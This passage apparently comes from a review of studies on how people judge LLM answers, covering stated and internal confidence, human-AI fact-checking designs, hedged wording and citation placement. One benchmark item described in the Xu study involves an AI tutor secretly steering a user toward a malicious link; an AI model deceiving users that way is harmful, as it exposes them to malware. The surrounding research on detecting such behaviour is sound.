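Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, but people's estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60, a difference the researchers call the discrimination gap. If the ratings for correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 0.9 to 1.1 for the models and 0.3 to 0.4 for people. The researchers also found a calibration gap, meaning that people's estimates were further from the models' actual accuracy than the models' internal confidence was. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

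In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and the certainty they expressed. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Their score for telling them apart (discrimination) was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* found no effect of length, but it measured agreement with the AI, so it could have missed a change in confidence.

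People were least confident when the explanation began with "I am not sure", more confident when it began with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when it began with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system whose wording matched the model's internal confidence by keeping only the trials in which the two happened to agree, and both gaps became smaller.

In this simulation, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, even when they correctly doubted the LLM's. Across these experiments, when participants chose a different answer from the LLM's, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM was right on 39% of the same questions. Better discrimination between right and wrong answers might help more in a verification task, where people only need to recognise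 that an answer is wrong. The researchers also selected questions across a wide range of model confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. In ordinary use, fewer answers might come with a useful sign of doubt.

### Can people rely on the confidence a model states?

A user can also ask an LLM to state its confidence as a percentage. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the models' confidence averaged 88%, nine percentage points above their accuracy. They were overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In the hardest version of a task about predicting a person's age at death, their confidence averaged 34%, but their chance of being right was below 10%. One set of questions resembled a verification task, because the models had to judge answers that the researchers supplied. About 52% of these answers were correct, and the models tended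 to overestimate the chance that an answer was correct.

The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, some of them newer, on 200 multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence each time gives an expected score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103, but five models did worse than guessing. One of the five was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, among Google's more recent models, which scored 0.367. Users therefore cannot assume that a new model's stated confidence is reliable.

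A model's stated confidence may not reflect the information it holds about whether its answer is right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models encode well-calibrated information of this kind, but that this information and their stated confidence lie along almost unrelated directions in their internal activity. The researchers made stated confidence match accuracy more closely by adjusting that activity.

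Stated confidence can also be badly wrong on average but still useful for ranking problems by how likely a model is to solve them. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose unsolved mathematical problems that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to estimate its chance for each. On the 87 problems in the main analysis, its average estimate was 62%, but it solved only 9 (10%). Still, a problem it solved had a higher estimate than one it did not solve about 71% of the time. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70.

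If stated confidence ranked finished answers this well, a person with time for only a few checks could start with the answers with the lowest confidence, even if all the percentages were far too high. The study is limited evidence for that, because the model made its estimates before attempting the problems and the ranking depends on only nine successes.

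## Which designs reduce one error without increasing the other?

If a model's confidence ranks its answers reasonably well, people could check only the answers with the lowest confidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tried this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) and compared nine ways of helping people with the checks. They reported how people did both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Any fair comparison of designs requires both results, because a design can reduce one error while increasing the other.

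### Sending people the doubtful cases

The task was to judge whether single sentences from responses by Gemini, Google's LLM, were accurate. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, is that phosphorus and nitrogen fertilize algae. Trained raters had decided by majority vote whether each of the 1,918 sentences was accurate.

The researchers also trained an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited through Prolific, who could search the web but had no AI help, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

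This task involves two AI outputs, the Gemini sentence and the fact-checker's verdict on it. Jain and colleagues measured reliance on the verdict, so over-reliance includes both passing a false sentence that the fact-checker wrongly passed and rejecting a true sentence that it wrongly rejected. A company that cares mainly about false sentences would need a separate rate for each error.

The researchers kept the fact-checker's verdict on the 1,638 sentences where its confidence was above 0.62, and had people judge the other 280. On those 280, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority vote of people without help was right 71.3% of the time. Dividing the work this way raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3% (p = .012). The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new ones.

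These figures also imply that the fact-checker was wrong on about 125 of the sentences it kept. People cannot catch those errors, even with better help, because they never see those sentences.

### Evidence without a verdict

To test which kind of help worked best on the doubtful sentences, the researchers drew ten separate groups of about 72 people from the same pool of Prolific participants. They spread participants from the first experiment evenly across the groups. One group worked without AI help. Eight saw different combinations of the fact-checker's search results, selected quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. The table shows how often people in three of the groups were right about the 280 sentences.

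| Help shown | Right when the fact-checker was right | Right when the fact-checker was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.85 | −0.13 |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 0.95 | −0.60 |

The 45% is calculated from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. The values of d′ and c are calculated by counting the fact-checker's verdict as the AI answer, even for people who did not see it.

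Search results with quotes, a form of evidence-only assistance, came closest to reducing one error without increasing the other. They reduced under-reliance from about 29% to 21% (p = .009), while over-reliance went from 38.5% to 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding reasoning and a verdict reduced under-reliance further, to 14%, but raised over-reliance to about 55%. As in earlier experiments with explanations, people became much more willing to accept the AI's judgement, and d′ was lower than with the quotes alone.

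People also did significantly worse on wrong verdicts when they saw the verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning (p = .042). Showing the verdict alone had no significant effect, but this is weak evidence that it is harmless, because one of the designs without a significant effect had nearly as large an estimated effect as the verdict with a confidence score.

Neither search results without selected quotes nor the two opposing outputs had a detectable effect on either error. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored them. The opposing outputs were twice as long as any other form of help and, like the two-sided explanations in other experiments, did not help people distinguish correct AI answers from incorrect ones.

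In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with passages rejected more correct answers than people with the full article, so evidence without a verdict does not always avoid under-reliance. Participants with passages had nowhere else to look, whereas DeepMind's raters could search the web when the quotes did not settle the matter. The quotes were also in a box on the same screen, where people are more likely to read evidence than behind a link. However, every form of assistance, including the quotes, made people slower than working alone.

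Whether to leave out the verdict also depends on how often it is right. At the rates in the table, people make more correct judgements with search results and quotes alone if the fact-checker is right less than about 74% of the time. Above that, they do better if they also see its reasoning and verdict. The fact-checker was right on only 60.5% of the sentences people judged. However, Jain and colleagues found that some other forms of help worked better than quotes on sentences where the fact-checker was more confident. The limit for choosing passages over explanations, calculated from the results of Irons and colleagues, was also about 74%.

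### Practice and pay

To collect enough ratings for majority votes, the researchers tested the design with search results and quotes again, this time on 264 people. The votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. With these votes, the combined system was 91.3% accurate, compared with 89.3% when it used votes from people without help. The fact-checker alone was 87.7% accurate.

The quotes may not account for all of the last two percentage points of gain. The 264 people could include participants from earlier rounds, who had already practised the task, while the 89.3% came from the first round. In a later round, the combined system reached 90.3% with practised people who had no help and 90.5% with those who saw quotes.

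Practice also made the more directive help harmful. People without help were now individually right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%, while those who saw the fact-checker's full output, including its confidence, were right on only 70.0% (p = .004). An assistant that helps new staff in a company's test could therefore still make its experienced staff less accurate.

Even at 91.3% accuracy, about 167 sentences had the wrong final judgement. About 125 of these were the fact-checker's errors on sentences nobody checked, so further gains would have to come mainly from a better fact-checker or a better way of choosing which sentences people check.

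The researchers also offered some people a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. Among people without help, accuracy on the sentences the fact-checker got wrong was 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it (p = .049). But among people offered the bonus, those who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict still did far worse on these sentences than those without help (p < .001). This is evidence that avoiding effort is not the only cause of over-reliance, because the bonus seems to have made people without help more careful but did not stop wrong verdicts from misleading the people who saw them.

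### Two candidate answers, or smaller questions

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether combining people and AI also works beyond fact-checking. The researchers collected 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some were about expert science or long stories, some required web searches, and others were about whether an AI assistant in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. They compared answers from GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, with those of people recruited through Prolific.

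They offered two kinds of help on the questions where the model was least confident. In one design, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. In the other, called subtask delegation, the model split each question into an average of about nine smaller ones. It answered those it was confident about, left the others to a person, and combined the results into a final answer. The table gives the share of correct final answers.

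| | No help | Two candidate answers | Subtask delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |

Seeing two candidate answers raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right (p = .006) and by 5.3 points when it was wrong (p = .21). Xu and colleagues take this difference as a sign of over-reliance. By Jain and colleagues' standard, there was no over-reliance, because people did no worse than they would have without help. The 95% confidence interval for the 5.3-point gain runs from −2.2 to +12.7, so the design may have slightly lowered accuracy when the model was wrong, but more likely raised it a little.

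The answers people chose measure reliance more directly. When the model was wrong, people picked one of its two suggestions 61% of the time. Of those picks, 22% were right, presumably because the model's other suggestion was sometimes correct, so people adopted a wrong suggestion in about 48% of cases. When the model was right, people picked a suggestion 77% of the time but gave the right answer only 60.9% of the time, so they picked the wrong suggestion in at least 16% of cases. Xu and colleagues noticed that people tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

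Subtask delegation did not reliably change accuracy in either row, but its effects varied greatly by question type. Accuracy rose from 45% without help to 55% on questions that required looking up several facts in turn, and from 37.5% to 62.5% on questions about long stories. However, the model did almost all of the long-story subtasks itself, so that improvement came from the model's work. On 12 expert science questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 8%.

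Delegation produced wrong answers to every question about suspicious behaviour. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model split this conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, such as removing weeds and keeping cats away, so the people working on them never had to consider the tutor's motives.

Xu and colleagues suggest that delegation carries less risk of over-reliance because people do not see the model's answers, but the interface they describe shows an AI answer beside each subtask. On average, the model left people only a fifth of the subtasks, so their contributions may have had little influence on the final answer. This could explain the lack of a clear effect in either direction.

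Combining people and the model raised accuracy on the whole test set from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in this study. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence did little to identify those questions. On the questions about suspicious behaviour, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Sending people the cases where the model is unsure works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong.

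### Citations that show a calculation

Quotes from the web cannot support a figure that a chatbot has calculated from a company's own data. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a citation that shows the steps behind such a figure when the user moves the cursor over it. For the claim that 31.3% of an online shop's mobile visitors from South Africa abandoned their carts, the citation shows that 67.3% put something in a cart and 36% went on to the checkout.

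The researchers tested these citations on 90 people who worked with data, split into three groups of 30. Each person rated ten claims, four of which were wrong, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). One group saw only the claims, one also saw the program code and its output, and one saw the citations.

| Average rating | Claims only | With code | With citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
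| Wrong claims | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

People who saw only the claims rated the wrong ones slightly higher than the correct ones. Adding citations raised the ratings of correct claims and lowered those of wrong ones, but the citations for wrong claims also marked the error in red. These marks were always right, so people only had to notice the colour. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether citations help when they show the steps but leave people to find the error.

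The group with code comes closer to testing evidence without a verdict. One wrong claim was that email brought in about 45% of visits by people aged 45 to 70. The code did not select that age group, so the figure covered visitors of all ages. A careful reader could find this mistake, but nothing pointed it out. Code raised the ratings of correct claims and lowered those of wrong ones (both p < .001), although people still rated wrong claims near the middle of the scale on average.

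In practice, an automatic checker would sometimes miss an error or mark a correct claim in red, and the DeepMind results suggest that people would often follow it even when it was wrong. Law and colleagues also measured how accurate the claims seemed, not whether people would act on them, so their ratings cannot be converted into H and F.

### Making people think first

Other designs change when people see the AI's answer. Cognitive forcing adds steps to an interface that make people think before they see or accept AI advice, such as answering first or waiting for the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that these steps reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations. They also found that people tended to trust and like a system less when they performed better with it. The steps most helped people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy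 demanding thought.

Someone who stops to think about an AI's answer can find reasons to reject it even when it is correct, so a drop in over-reliance does not show that people are judging answers better. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* examines both errors in 400 participants who attempted LSAT questions and estimated quantities from images. Everyone answered alone before seeing an LLM's advice, a step often used to make people think for themselves. The researchers then added a disclaimer about relying on the LLM, highlighted uncertain parts of its response, or left its answer implicit.

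These interventions reduced over-reliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, most likely because people also adopted less of the correct advice. This would be expected if the interventions mainly made people more sceptical. In some contexts, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice, so their confidence could not be used to find the mistakes.

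An interface can also give people evidence to read while they wait for the answer. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for food scientists that shows the retrieved evidence before it reveals the AI's answer. Users can trace a claim back to a sentence in a research paper, correct a faulty search and generate the answer again. In a study with six people experienced in food science, some inspected the evidence before seeing the answer and traced mismatches back to the search. They could not verify information that was missing from both the search results and their own knowledge. The study was qualitative and does not show whether the system reduces either error.

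### Hedged wording

Developers can also have a model express doubt in its answers. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could consult any source. Most of them also saw an LLM's answers, half of which were wrong. In two of the groups, half of the answers included a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

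People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the LLM less and answered more questions correctly. General hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to less over-reliance on wrong answers, although some over-reliance remained.

The gain in accuracy could have come from greater caution alone, without people getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When half of the answers are correct, accuracy is (H + 1 − F)/2, so it rises whenever F falls by more than H does. With a d′ of 1 and a c of −1, H is 0.93, F is 0.69, and people are right 62% of the time. If hedges make them more cautious, moving c to −0.5 but leaving d′ at 1, H falls to 0.84, F falls to 0.50, and people are right 67% of the time.

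If only 10% of the answers were wrong, the same shift would lower accuracy from 87% to 81%, because people would reject many more correct answers than wrong ones. Hedges placed at random are therefore most useful when errors are common or harmful. They might also help people tell right answers from wrong ones if they led people to check the answer elsewhere. Hedges that depend on the model's internal confidence are more promising, since they would appear more often on wrong answers. In the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, matching the wording to internal confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

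### Where models place citations

Many products let the model decide which sentences get a citation, and readers can check a cited sentence more easily. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, gave 402 people pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which one needed a citation more. They then asked 11 LLMs to choose between the same sentences. The table shows how often people and some of the models chose sentences that contained numbers or people's names.

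| | Chose sentences with numbers | Chose sentences with names |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.9% | 51.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.8% | 42.5% |
| Llama 70B | 57.7% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Small | 48.0% | 43.9% |

All 11 models chose both kinds of sentence less often than people did. Claude Sonnet 4 came close to the human rate on both, and GPT-5 on numbers, so the gap is not inevitable in LLMs. Nearly all the models were more likely than people to choose sentences that Wikipedia's editors had marked "citation needed". Llama 70B, for example, chose them 74.8% of the time, compared with 58.7% for people. Ando and Harada attribute this to the models' training data, where the label is common.

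The best model agreed with people on only 62.7% of choices overall, when guessing would give 50%. Only one person judged each pair, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences of taste. Training on people's choices brought some models closer to human preferences but made Llama 70B slightly worse.

Missing citations on numbers could cause over-reliance or under-reliance. The main finding about the capercaillie is a fall in nest predation, reported in percentages. If a model cites only the sentence about the study's location, readers have no source for that finding. Some might reject the correct figures, as physicians often did with correct advice that had no supportive citation. Others might accept wrong figures because the citation on the location makes the whole answer look well sourced. Ando and Harada did not test these effects, and a model may not place citations in its own answers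 the way it does when choosing between two sentences.

A model's answer could also include a note on what its sources do not establish. If the passages about the capercaillie don't mention the weather, the note would show readers that the evidence for the list of threats is incomplete. This could keep them from accepting the whole list because two items are confirmed, or from taking the gap as proof that the list is wrong.

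DeepMind's fact-checker could rate a sentence "Accurate", "Inaccurate", "Unsupported" or "Disputed". But it never used "Unsupported" or "Disputed" as its overall verdict on the 1,918 sentences, perhaps because of how the researchers had trained it. When Jain and colleagues scored people's ratings, they counted "Unsupported" as "Inaccurate" and "Can't confidently assess" as a mistake. This scoring gives raters no credit for recognising that the evidence is insufficient, and training a model on such scores would reward guessing.
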